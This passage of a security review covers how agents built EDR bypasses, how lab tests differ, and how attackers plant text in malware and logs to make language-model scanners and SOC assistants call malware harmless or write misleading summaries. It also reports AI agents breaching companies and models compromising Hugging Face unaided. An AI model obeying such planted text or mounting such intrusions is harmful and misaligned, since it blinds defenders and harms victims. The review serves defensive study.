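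Yuan and colleagues examined this more closely with the GLM and DeepSeek models. With a single attempt at the product, each model succeeded in 14 of 18 runs. Neither total rose when the agent had more attempts but was told only whether each one had passed. When the agent could see which checks had failed, GLM's total rose to 15 and DeepSeek's to 17.

Removing the library of known methods made a bigger difference, cutting DeepSeek's successes from 17 to 13 and GLM's from 15 to 9. The agents were mainly adapting published ideas into programs that were new to the products. Hiding the reason for a block would therefore give an attacker less help, but it would not have prevented most of these successes.

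Fifty of the 71 successes used a legitimate, digitally signed program to load the malicious code, exploiting the trust that products place in such software. Incer and colleagues had assumed that few attackers could obtain a trusted signature, but an attacker who can misuse someone else's signed program doesn't need one. Vendors could look more closely at what signed programs load, although many harmless programs also load code from other files.

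### What routine tests use as attacks

Most buyers instead see scores or certificates from laboratories that regularly test security products. These usually look far better than the results above.

AVLab, a Polish laboratory, tests security products against malware six times a year. According to AMTSO's *AVLab Cybersecurity Foundation Advanced In-the-Wild Malware 2026 Test Series* (2026), the samples come from honeypots, decoy systems that attract real attacks. AVLab downloads each sample through a browser and records whether the product stops it during the download or after it starts running. In AVLab's *Recent Results in September 2025* (2025), 15 products faced 401 samples and blocked an average of 100% after rounding. AVLab then raised the score needed for a certificate from 99% to 99.6%, according to its *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026). Because scores are so close to the maximum,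 a buyer can learn more from how long a product takes to clean up. In one case, Avast needed over 97 seconds.

AV-Comparatives tests business products with material similar to that in its consumer test, discussed earlier. Its *Business Test Factsheet March-April 2026* (2026) lists 200 cases involving malicious web addresses and 1,000 samples of recent malware. The laboratory runs a separate test of multi-stage attacks, which its *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) describes as a test of protection against threats to an organisation's whole infrastructure. This test is harder, and 11 of 14 products passed it in 2026, according to AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026).

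SE Labs, in London, combines the two approaches. Between April and June 2026, it tested six business products against 25 targeted attacks and 75 public threats that it found in emails and on websites. In a targeted attack, the testers try to take control of the computer, copy a document, gain higher privileges and then use them, for example to steal passwords. All six products stopped every public threat. Four also stopped every targeted attack, while Sophos missed one and Microsoft missed two.

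Each year MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, chooses one or more groups of attackers and reproduces their known methods against each product. The 2025 round had two scenarios, one based on a criminal group and the other on Chinese-aligned espionage. The scenarios included misuse of legitimate software, which tests of malicious files tend to miss.

None of these tests involves writing new programs for one product at a time, as agents did in BypassGym. AVLab and AV-Comparatives collect malware that is already circulating. MITRE reproduces methods that attack groups have already used. SE Labs exposes every product to the same threats. Its testers build attacks with free hacking tools, but the laboratory says "we do not write unique malware" and that there is therefore no technical reason for any product to do badly.

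Using the same attacks on every product makes the comparison fair, because no product faces a more determined attacker than another. However, nobody looks for the weaknesses particular to each product. A shared set of attacks would not include a test like Skylight's, which depended on how one vendor treated one game.

### False alarms and settings

Unlike BypassGym, routine tests measure whether a product wrongly blocks legitimate programs. A product that blocked every unfamiliar program would be useless in an office, but it would have done very well in BypassGym.

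AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) certifies only products that score at least 90% in the malware test and raise no false alarms on common business software. SE Labs tested six products on 100 legitimate programs and websites, and all six handled every one correctly. SE Labs penalises a product more for blocking popular software than for blocking obscure software. AVLab's January report describes no test of harmless programs, so its scores could in principle favour an overcautious product.

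False alarms are harder to judge when the attacker uses legitimate tools. MITRE began recording alert volume in 2024, and the head of its evaluations told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates (*Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*). AV-Comparatives (2026) also runs a test with blocking turned off to check whether products can distinguish an attack from normal administration. Nine products earned a certificate, but the laboratory does not name those that failed, so a buyer can't tell whether an unlisted product failed or never took part.

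A product's settings can affect all these results. SE Labs follows each vendor's recommendations. AVLab mostly uses default settings with browser protection added, and lists its changes. For Elastic's product, AVLab set every form of protection to block. A customer who fears interrupting legitimate work may choose more cautious settings, such as those in CrowdStrike's sample policy. That customer cannot count on the protection rate from a test in which everything was set to block.

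SecurityWeek quoted a similar warning that vendors claiming 100% in MITRE's evaluations may have turned on settings unrealistic in practice, or may be showing only their best results. Palo Alto Networks (2025), however, states that its product detected every technique in two successive rounds without configuration changes.

### The vendors that left MITRE's evaluations

Vendors can choose whether to take part in MITRE's evaluations, and many have stopped. In *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, Poireault (2026) counts 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Techzine reports a peak of 30 in 2022 and 29 participants in 2023, but gives the same figures for 2024 and 2025.

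Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round of the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations. Selvaraj (2025) explained in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations* that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its own security programme and on new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks also cited priorities for their staff.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) suggests other reasons for the vendors' withdrawal. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, acknowledged that his team tried to make the test harder each year and sometimes got the balance wrong. A forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had also lapsed. An engineering director at CrowdStrike, which took part in 2025, called the evaluations "vendor theater" and argued that companies were spending heavily on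 publicity rather than better security.

These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much a fear of poor results contributed. CrowdStrike was absent from the 2024 round and Microsoft from the 2025 round, so buyers can't compare the two directly in either year. Clancy warns against comparing results from different years because the test changes so much, and MITRE does not rank products.

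Some of these vendors have joined PIVOT, a new SE Labs programme. Its testers imitate state-backed groups and other serious attackers and follow each attack from beginning to end. Participants include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom. SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027, after analysts at the research firms Gartner and Forrester check the evidence. MITRE's evaluations are also continuing, and the security company Field Effect (2026) announced that it would take part in the 2026 round.

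### Why a product can score well on one test and badly on the other

Three products appeared in both SE Labs' test and BypassGym, a few months apart in 2026.

| Product | Attacks stopped, SE Labs | Agents' successes, BypassGym |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 100 of 100 | 13 of 15 |
| Sophos | 99 of 100 | 11 of 15 |
| Microsoft | 98 of 100 | 15 of 15 |

Both columns can be correct because they measure different things. A routine test estimates the average share of known malicious items z that a product stops. BypassGym tests whether an attacker can find at least one altered version T(z) that the product doesn't stop. That version may not exist until the attacker makes it, in which case it can't affect the routine test's average.

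Repeated attempts explain only a small part of the difference. Products in AV-Comparatives' consumer test stopped 99.79% of samples on average. If an attacker's programs were like those samples and each had an independent chance of getting through, at least one of ten would get through about 2% of the time (1 − 0.9979¹⁰ ≈ 0.02). The agents in BypassGym succeeded on their first attempt in 64% of runs. Their programs were evidently very different from the malware in a routine test. Vendors may already have signatures for that malware, reports of it from other customers or similar training examples.

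BypassGym's baseline, which used the same products and toolkits, supports this explanation. The products stopped 15 of the 18 standard programs. But when agents tried to build new programs to deliver payloads from the same toolkits, they failed in only 19 of 90 runs, two of them because the model refused the task. Recognising a well-known program evidently gave little protection against a new one with the same purpose.

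The routine score is more useful for an organisation that mostly faces mass-produced malware. SE Labs also notes that attackers still don't need new malware to get into an organisation, because they can combine familiar tools with a convincing phone call. An organisation that expects a tailored attack has more reason to worry about the BypassGym result, even though that test left out email filters, web filters and analysts.

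SE Labs' results weakly suggest the same difference. Across the six products, public threats caused no compromises in 450 encounters, while targeted attacks caused three in 150. The products detected all three attacks but failed to stop them, so any further defence depended on someone acting on the alerts.

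## Attacks on language-model tools that read files and alerts

The learned detectors described so far turn a file or connection into numbers and return a score. A newer class of security product uses a large language model, which reads evidence as text and replies in text. Two examples mentioned in *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) are VirusTotal's Code Insight, which summarises code from a malware analyst's point of view, and Microsoft's file analysis in Defender. Other tools summarise incidents, recommend a response, or propose whether to close an alert.

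A program is usually too large for the model to read whole, so ordinary software first extracts selected evidence, such as the file's readable text, the system functions it uses and the company it names as its maker. A SOC assistant collects log entries, tickets and notes in a similar way. The tool then combines this material with its operator's instructions and gives it all to the model as one input.

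Attackers write much of what these tools read. A malware author chooses the text inside the file, and the sender of an e-mail writes its body. Someone trying to break into a website chooses which address to request and which username to try, and the site logs both. Language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data, so an attacker can place text in the data and hope that the model follows it as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that delivering this text takes the attacker no extra effort, because security systems record hostile requests by design.

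The harm depends on what the tool does. If it gives verdicts, it may label malware as harmless or refuse to finish the analysis. If it writes summaries, it may leave out the attack, and an analyst who trusts the summary may never open the original records. If it can run commands or change settings, the attacker may be able to use those permissions against the defender.

### Text planted in real malware

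Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (June 2025) described the first publicly documented case, a Windows program called Skynet that an anonymous user had uploaded to VirusTotal. The program contained text telling any model that read its code to drop its task and report no malware. When the researchers gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, both models ignored the text and continued the analysis. Skynet seemed half-finished and may have been an experiment, since it printed the data it collected instead of sending it anywhere.

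Similar text then appeared in software packages, which developers download from public libraries and build into their own programs. Koi, a security company, found a package on npm, the main library for JavaScript, that imitated a popular programming tool and stole passwords and keys. It had almost 17,000 downloads. The package contained a line of text, which the program never used, assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. Koi doesn't know whether this caused any scanner to miss the package, but its own scanner looks for such text and flagged the package because of it.

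By 2026, some attackers were trying to make the model refuse to analyse their malware. In June, SC Media reported on malicious packages in PyPI, the main package repository for Python, that opened with a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Researchers at the security company Socket thought the attackers wanted the model to refuse before it reached the malware. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) described the same trick in a sample of Shai-Hulud, the wider malware family behind these packages. However, Zscaler compared three waves of the campaign and found text aimed at AI scanners only in the PyPI wave.

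Two cases involve groups that researchers associate with states:

- SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a Mac backdoor that its researchers linked to North Korea with high confidence. It contained 38 fake system messages about crashes, full disks and similar failures, apparently to make an AI tool abandon the analysis.
- ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help with a nuclear weapon.

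ESET also summarises an attack that didn't rely on persuasion. An npm package repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill a model's context window before the model reached the malicious code.

These cases show that attackers expect language models to inspect their files. None of the reports identifies a security tool that the text fooled, and only Check Point describes testing it on named models. SentinelLABS and ESET infer the text's purpose from its wording and give no success rate.

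Small experiments suggest that whether refusal bait works depends heavily on the model and the bait. In *Acoda* (2026), a study of ways to protect code from AI analysis, researchers added risky-looking code to ten samples and ran each three times through two small models, DS-Coder-6.7B and CodeLlama-7B. Each model refused in some of its 30 outputs, but in fewer than half. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), text that did nothing in the program, including references to weapons, had no effect on Claude Opus 4.6 in seven tests. Claude refused to help with readable code containing functions that behaved like malware in all three repeated trials, but it fully analysed such functions in a test where the code was scrambled.

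A refusal helps the attacker only if the tool treats "no answer" as "no threat" and lets the malware through. If the tool holds the file for a person to review, the refusal takes some analyst time and draws attention to the file.

### A false explanation instead of an instruction

Current models seem fairly good at ignoring blunt orders. Choi and colleagues tested whether a false explanation works better. They added a block of text, which never runs, to 50 malicious Windows programs. The text presented the program as part of a legitimate security product, whose normal work would account for the suspicious functions, and gave the model no orders.

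Gemini 2.5 Pro had classified 35 of the original programs as malicious. The table shows how three models classified the altered versions of those 35, with one attempt per file.

| Model | Harmless | Suspicious or undecided | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Direct instructions had changed none of Gemini's 35 verdicts to "harmless", so a test that used only direct instructions would have made Gemini look safe. The explanation worked because Gemini still detected the suspicious functions but treated them as having an innocent purpose.

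The results for GPT and Claude are harder to interpret because the researchers selected the files based on Gemini's original verdicts. GPT had apparently rated at least nine of the files merely suspicious before the alterations, so the attack probably caused no more than 16 of GPT's 25 weaker verdicts. A weaker verdict can still help the attacker if analysts handle the most serious cases first.

The explanation also has to fit the program. When Choi and colleagues adapted the explanation to 40 malicious Linux programs, many of which resembled malware for routers and similar devices, Gemini classified 16 as harmless and the other two models classified none as harmless. They left the programs' code unchanged but did not run the altered files to check that they still worked.

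### Misleading summaries and misjudged alerts

Pandey and Bhujang tested a simple SOC assistant built on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They planted four kinds of text in malicious log entries: direct instructions, false claims of authority, imitations of the log's own structure, and instructions made to look encoded. They tested each kind against four levels of defence on three tasks, which gave 48 conditions. For each condition, they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious.

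The table shows the success rate of the most effective text in each case. A summary counted as misleading if it accepted the planted claim, left out the attack or wrongly concluded that the entry was harmless. Advice counted as unsafe if it recommended doing nothing or discouraged the analyst from escalating.

| Defence | Malicious entries called harmless | Misleading summaries | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|
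| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marking log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, plus a keyword filter | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Direct instructions and instructions made to look encoded never changed a verdict. False authority worked best on verdicts, and imitated structure on undefended summaries. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, based on earlier research, had predicted that direct instructions would succeed 92% of the time, so advice about prompt injection seems to go out of date quickly.

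The 96% result is the clearest evidence of the danger in summaries. Almost all of those summaries omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, without explicitly labelling the entry harmless. A monitor that looked only for a false "harmless" label would have missed them. The experiment did not include human readers, so it is unknown how often an analyst would have believed the summaries.

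*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested newer models on four tasks: judging an alert's severity, summarising an incident, recommending a response, and extracting indicators of compromise (details such as malicious web addresses that defenders can search for elsewhere). The tests used 64 attacked cases per task for each model. Some attacks put all their text in one record, while others spread it over several records or planted it in notes that the model would read again later.

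Without a defence, the models failed on 8% to 23% of the summaries, far below GPT-4o mini's worst result. But the two tests scored summaries differently, and in the newer one a summary could pass with only half the required points. The models did worse at judging severity. The table shows the share of attacked alerts to which each model gave the wrong severity. The second column counts only alerts that the model had judged correctly before the attack.

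| Model | Wrong, no defence | Wrong only after the attack | Wrong with filter | Wrong with rules | Wrong with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 21.9% | 73.4% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4% | 18.8% | 50.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56.3% | 25.0% | 68.8% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.6% | 25.0% | 40.6% | 7.8% | 4.7% |

The study calls the first column "attack success", but Claude would have got more than half of those alerts wrong without the planted text. The second column is a better measure of the harm, and by that measure planted text still caused errors in roughly one judgement in four or five.

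### Misuse of the tool's permissions

Check Point Research warned in 2025 that some malware-analysis set-ups let the model run commands on the analyst's computer. In these set-ups, planted text might lead the tool to delete evidence, close other alerts or send out confidential files, as well as to give a bad answer.

There is much less evidence for this harm. In the nearest real case, SC Media described malware that installed extra tools for AI coding assistants, with hidden instructions in the tools' descriptions to collect passwords and keys. The malware could then send these to the attacker. A SOC assistant that reads untrusted text and has access to credentials could be vulnerable in the same way, but this case doesn't show how often such an attack would work. The two SOC experiments don't show this either, because their models only gave verdicts, summaries and recommendations and could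 not take any actions.

### Separating evidence from instructions

The simplest defence is to mark the attacker's text as untrusted and tell the model not to obey it. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, this cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on verdicts from 68% to 15%, but three-quarters of summaries were still misleading under the most effective attack. When Choi and colleagues told Gemini to treat everything inside a file as an unproven claim, the number of malicious programs it called harmless fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. Both defences still depend on the model's judgement, because the model still reads the planted text.

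Filtering out suspicious text can make models less accurate. In Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's test, a filter used alone raised the error rate on severity for all four models, probably because it removed evidence along with the planted text. The same problem is more obvious when the task is to extract indicators, because a malicious web address is text the attacker wrote and also what the analyst needs. With a filter designed for summaries, the models succeeded in only 39% to 58% of extraction cases. A version that set possible indicators aside before filtering raised this to between 91% and 98%.

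Fixed rules outside the model did much better on severity. For example, if the evidence matched a pattern for misuse of a privileged account, the system marked the alert critical regardless of the model's conclusion. The rules also corrected many errors unrelated to the attack, at least 12 in 64 cases judging by Claude's results. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares wrote the patterns by hand and acknowledge that they apply only to the situations tested, so some of the improvement may come from rules that happened to suit the test. In a separate test on public security records with GPT-5.4, the complete system succeeded in 91.4% of attacked cases, compared with 83.6% to 86.7% for three existing prompt-injection filters.

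### Requiring proof and limiting what the tool can do

A tool can also require stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to a person. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested AI agents on 1,247 alerts from a four-day attack scenario. Every existing approach missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. The agents were more likely to dismiss a real attack when a search returned no records. Asking a model to review its decision in the same conversation introduced more errors than it fixed.

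The researchers then built a system that had to propose a decision, face an independent challenge, and meet a higher standard of evidence to dismiss an alert. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. These figures measure how well the system investigates but don't show whether it would resist text planted to supply the evidence needed for dismissal.

Choi and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check a file's digital signature and tell the model whether the named maker is verified, unverified or contradicted. They did not test this, but it would expose a false claim about who made the file. It would help less against malware that runs through someone else's signed program, as most of the successful programs in BypassGym did. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares's system blocks high-risk actions unless the model cites at least two sources, but one attacker could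 supply both by writing to several logs.

Limiting permissions works even if the model is completely deceived. An assistant that can only read records and draft a report can't delete the records. Human approval of risky actions adds some protection, but less if the approver relies on a summary written by the same model.

A second detector of a different kind gives the attacker another obstacle. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, June 2026) reproduces Socket's assessment that signatures and behavioural rules still work against files with refusal bait. The bait mainly threatens systems that consult a language model first and rely on it too heavily. As with the monotone models discussed earlier, the second detector helps only if its alarm counts even when the other model finds nothing wrong.

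The two detectors may also fail together. Choi and colleagues found that Windows Defender stopped detecting 10 of 39 programs after they added the false explanation. This happened because the extra material changed the file features that Defender checks. About a month after the Mac backdoor described by SentinelLABS was uploaded, VirusTotal's static scanners still did not detect it, although Apple's built-in protection recognised that exact file.

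### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers have barely tested these defences against adaptive attacks. Choi and colleagues chose their attack text before the experiment and did not revise it to get past the defensive instructions. Pandey and Bhujang did not let the attacker learn from the model's answers either.

Dai and Guerra-Manzanares wrote attacks with their defence's rules in mind for only 12 cases, and they did not revise those attacks after seeing the results. GPT-5.4 handled 11 of the 12 cases correctly without the defence, and the remaining one with the rules in place. Since the attacks hardly worked on the undefended model, the test provides almost no evidence about how well the defence works.

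Outside security products, stronger adaptive attacks have bypassed defences against prompt injection, according to 2025 work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues cited in *Cloak and Detonate* (2026), a study of malicious add-ons for AI agents. An attacker who can buy a SOC assistant can practise against it privately, as with an antivirus product, so the success rates measured with fixed text are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve.

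## What incident records show about attackers' methods and speed

Experiments show what attackers could do to a learned detector. Records of real intrusions are the main evidence on whether attackers try this or find it easier to go around the detector. They also give some idea of how long defenders have to respond, although the companies that publish them measure different intervals and usually have products or services to sell.

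### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

Many of the attacks described above calculate which change would lower a model's score most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argued that actual criminals use much simpler methods. Four of the six researchers worked in industry, and another, Fabio Pierazzi, had led the study of problem-space attacks discussed earlier.

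Researchers searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident caused by inputs optimised to fool a model. A security company then gave them data from a phishing detector in commercial use. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers had used for decades. NIST's example of 100 adversarial phishing pages appears to come from the same case.

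Attackers use simple methods partly because they face a whole system rather than a single model. Facebook's spam filter had four layers, and the outer ones were meant to stop attacks at scale, including floods of test messages. Deep learning was most useful in the last layer, which few messages reached. The verdict drew on several layers and came after a delay, so a spammer whose message disappeared couldn't easily tell which layer had caught it. A query-based search would therefore have had little useful feedback.

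Attackers also have to consider the time and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on what they knew about phishing, and a criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's approach. Most research papers count queries but leave out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote the head of AI at Sophos, who thought the expensive part was building a tool that produces varied attacks, not optimising any one of them.

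That last point is weaker now, since the agents in BypassGym did much of this engineering without expert guidance. The broader argument has held up better. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats it for network detectors, arguing that an intruder can't see the model's gradients and that these systems aren't designed to answer outsiders' queries. It describes small changes made without any knowledge of the model as the most practical attack.

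However, attackers may still be able to evade a detector without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep the best one. McFadden and colleagues' success with randomly chosen code fragments suggests this can work quite well.

It is also hard to know what would show that an attacker had computed gradients, because someone who optimises a file on their own computer leaves no trace of the calculation on the victim's network. The investigator finds only a file that the product let through. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, and when asking whether real attackers compute gradients, they answer "We cannot prove it (yet)".

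The supposed counterexamples are mostly weak. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published cases of real-world attacks on machine learning, many from a list kept by MITRE. In some cases, academics attacked a production system without malicious purpose. The Cylance bypass was similar, because a security firm found and announced it.

Since then, real attackers have started to target models directly. The malware authors who planted refusal bait and false instructions in their files were trying to influence a language model with written sentences. The claim about gradients therefore still fits the public record, but we can no longer infer from it that criminals ignore the model.

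### Ways round the detector

The largest recent set of incident records comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 32% of intrusions, by voice phishing in 11%, and through another attacker's earlier compromise in 10%.

Email phishing fell to 6%, from 14% in 2024. Kutscher attributes this to better automated controls on email, which he says have led attackers to switch to the telephone. Typically, the caller persuades a help desk to reset an employee's login, so there is no malicious attachment for a model to score. If he is right, attackers responded to better detectors by changing channel rather than by disguising their emails more cleverly.

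Many intruders also avoid malware once inside. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) describes groups that stay for more than a year by using stolen credentials and the victim's own administration tools. According to ThreatCluster's *Cybersecurity Breach*, a summary of CrowdStrike's annual report, 82% of the incidents CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 involved no malware. An EDR product can still flag such intruders' behaviour, and CrowdStrike did find these cases.

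A third way to evade EDR is to work on equipment that doesn't run it. Companies generally can't install EDR on the routers and virtual private network (VPN) gateways at the edge of their networks, and often can't install it on hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual servers on one physical machine. An intruder who controls a hypervisor can copy a virtual server's disk and extract the company's password database from the copy. Even a working EDR product on that server records nothing, because the copying happens outside the server. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on such equipment, lasted 393 days on average.

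These records support Apruzzese and colleagues' view that intruders take the easier route. They don't show how often an intruder evaded a learned detector, because investigators classify cases by how the attacker got in, not by whether each security product detected the attack. If an attacker got in through an exploit and the endpoint product then failed to detect their malware, the case would count as an exploit. Attackers also still use malware. In 2025, Mandiant saw backdoors, ransomware, and programs that steal passwords, and each of these may have had to get past a detector.

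### Twenty-two seconds and fourteen days

Two of Mandiant's figures seem to contradict each other, because one shows attackers' times falling from hours to seconds and the other shows attackers staying undiscovered for longer. The table lists both alongside CrowdStrike's best-known measure, breakout time, which IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?* defines as the time from an attacker's first access to their move to another machine.

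| Measure | From | To | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off time (Mandiant, median) | First group gets in | Second group has access | Over 8 hours (2022) | 22 seconds |
| Breakout time (CrowdStrike, average) | Attacker gets in | Attacker reaches another machine | About 48 minutes (2024) | 29 minutes |
| Time to discovery (Mandiant, median) | Attacker gets in | Someone finds out | 11 days (2024) | 14 days |

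The hand-off time concerns intrusions by two groups. The first specialises in gaining access, often through malicious advertisements or fake browser updates, and the second carries out the serious attack, such as ransomware. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, and finding a buyer took hours. Now the two often cooperate from the start, with the first group installing the second's malware or remote connection during the initial infection, so the second group has access almost immediately.

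Handing access to a second group within 22 seconds requires planning and an ordinary installation script, but no AI. Mandiant notes that the second group can use the access whenever it likes, so the damage may not begin right away. The first alert looks minor. An analyst may see common malware from a malicious advertisement and leave it for later, when a ransomware group already has a way in. In 2025, 30% of ransomware intrusions started from an earlier compromise, twice the share in 2024. Mandiant therefore advises SOCs to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, which is sensible but greatly increases the number of urgent alerts.

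The median time to discovery rose mainly because Mandiant handled more cases that had gone undiscovered for a long time. Espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities, each had a median of 122 days. Suppose an investigator has five cases, discovered after 2, 5, 11, 14 and 120 days. The median is 11 days. If two more espionage cases of 120 days arrive, the median rises to 14, although the first five cases are unchanged.

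Attackers who move fast may also reveal themselves. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, who wanted to be paid. Spies have no such reason to contact their victims. Criminals could therefore get faster while the typical intrusion in Mandiant's records takes longer to find. Victims' own detection also improved by one measure, as organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

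### What breakout time leaves out

CrowdStrike (2026) announced the 29-minute average in February, and a fastest case of 27 seconds. The average covers "eCrime", meaning financially motivated groups, so it doesn't describe spies. CrowdStrike called the change a 65% increase in speed, which implies the earlier average of 48 minutes in the table. The 27-second case is a single extreme, so it is a poor guide to what a SOC usually faces.

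Breakout time can be measured only for intruders who reach a second machine. If defenders get better at stopping slow intruders on the first machine, those cases drop out and the average breakout time falls, even if attackers are no faster than before. CrowdStrike doesn't separate this effect from a real increase in speed.

Breakout time can also miss the worst part of an attack, which may be the theft of data. In one 2025 intrusion, the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) described a group that stole data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The group worked through online business services that employees reach with a single login, where an attacker may not need to move between computers. The announcement covered the first half of 2026 but gave no new average breakout time, so 29 minutes is still the latest average.

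CrowdStrike found that 88% of the exploitation it observed in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of someone publishing a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) gives a November figure of 91%, with the fastest attack after 35 minutes. These percentages leave out flaws that nobody attacked, so they don't show that attackers exploit nine in ten published flaws within two days. But a company that takes a week to install an urgent update will often be too late for the flaws that attackers exploit.

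The two companies miss different kinds of intrusion. Mandiant investigates organisations that hire it after discovering a problem, which probably favours large victims and serious cases. CrowdStrike mostly sees what happens on computers that run its software, so it is less likely to see an intruder who stays on a router. Neither can count an intrusion that nobody found. Even when an intrusion is found, a company that keeps its logs for 90 days can't reconstruct how a 393-day intrusion began.

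Both companies also profit from alarm. CrowdStrike ends the account of breakout times in its February announcement by urging security teams to be faster than the adversary, and it sells products that promise this. This incentive probably affects which measurements a company publishes, since a 27-second record attracts more attention than a median would, but it is no reason to think the measurements are false.

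### Intrusions run by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets. *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, summarises the case and puts the agent's autonomy at 80% to 90%. Anthropic detected, attributed and wrote up the campaign itself, and the post objects that nobody else corroborated it. An AI company can observe such an attack unusually well because it can read the attacker's exchanges with the model, but outsiders without that access have to take its word for what it saw.

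The cases from 2026 involve both skilled and unskilled attackers:

- Anthropic described another espionage campaign in September, which Saxton (2026), in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, recounts. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations between March and August, many of them in Ukraine. They stole the development software for a military drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart.
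- An amateur in Addis Ababa breached at least 14 companies with two commercial coding agents, according to flyingpenguin. He gave the agents very brief requests and presented the work as authorised testing. OALABS, a malware research group, published the full session logs in June.
- OpenAI models compromised the AI platform Hugging Face without a person directing them. Alspach (2026), in *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*, reports the view of CrowdStrike's chief executive that the damage stayed limited because the models had a limited goal, and not because security tools stopped them.
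- CrowdStrike tracked about 26 groups using AI agents in a single 30-day period, more than in the whole year before. Its head of intelligence, Adam Meyers, gave this figure in an interview that Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, published under a paid media partnership for CrowdStrike's conference.

The Addis Ababa case is the most informative of these because other people can read the logs, so the evidence doesn't rest solely on the word of an AI company or a security vendor. It also supports CrowdStrike's October warning that low-skilled hackers would become much more dangerous over the following year (Geller, 2026, *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*). An amateur who can break into 14 companies adds to a SOC's workload even when working slowly.

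Meyers also described an agent that ran 1,100 commands in 58 minutes for a group that CrowdStrike calls VAULT PANDA. That is about one command every three seconds, faster than anyone could type but slow for a script. More importantly, he claimed that CrowdStrike watched the agent learn as it went, which a fixed script can't do. He did not say how many of the commands achieved anything.

Some malware now queries a language model while it runs. Kutscher names two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that do this to evade detection. If a program gets its instructions from a model, its file contains less of the suspicious code that a static detector looks for. But the program then has to contact the model, and the network sensor may detect that traffic. Another program, QUIETVAULT, searched the victim's computer for installed AI tools and used one to look for software developers' access tokens,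 so the attacker didn't have to supply a model.

Two widely quoted statistics on AI attacks are easy to misread. CrowdStrike reported 89% growth in activity by groups that use AI for some purpose, such as writing scripts. That figure is not the share of attacks that use AI or the share that AI runs. CrowdStrike also reported that alerts triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as alerts triggered by people, but many companies now run their own agents, and CrowdStrike didn't report how many of the alerts came from attackers.

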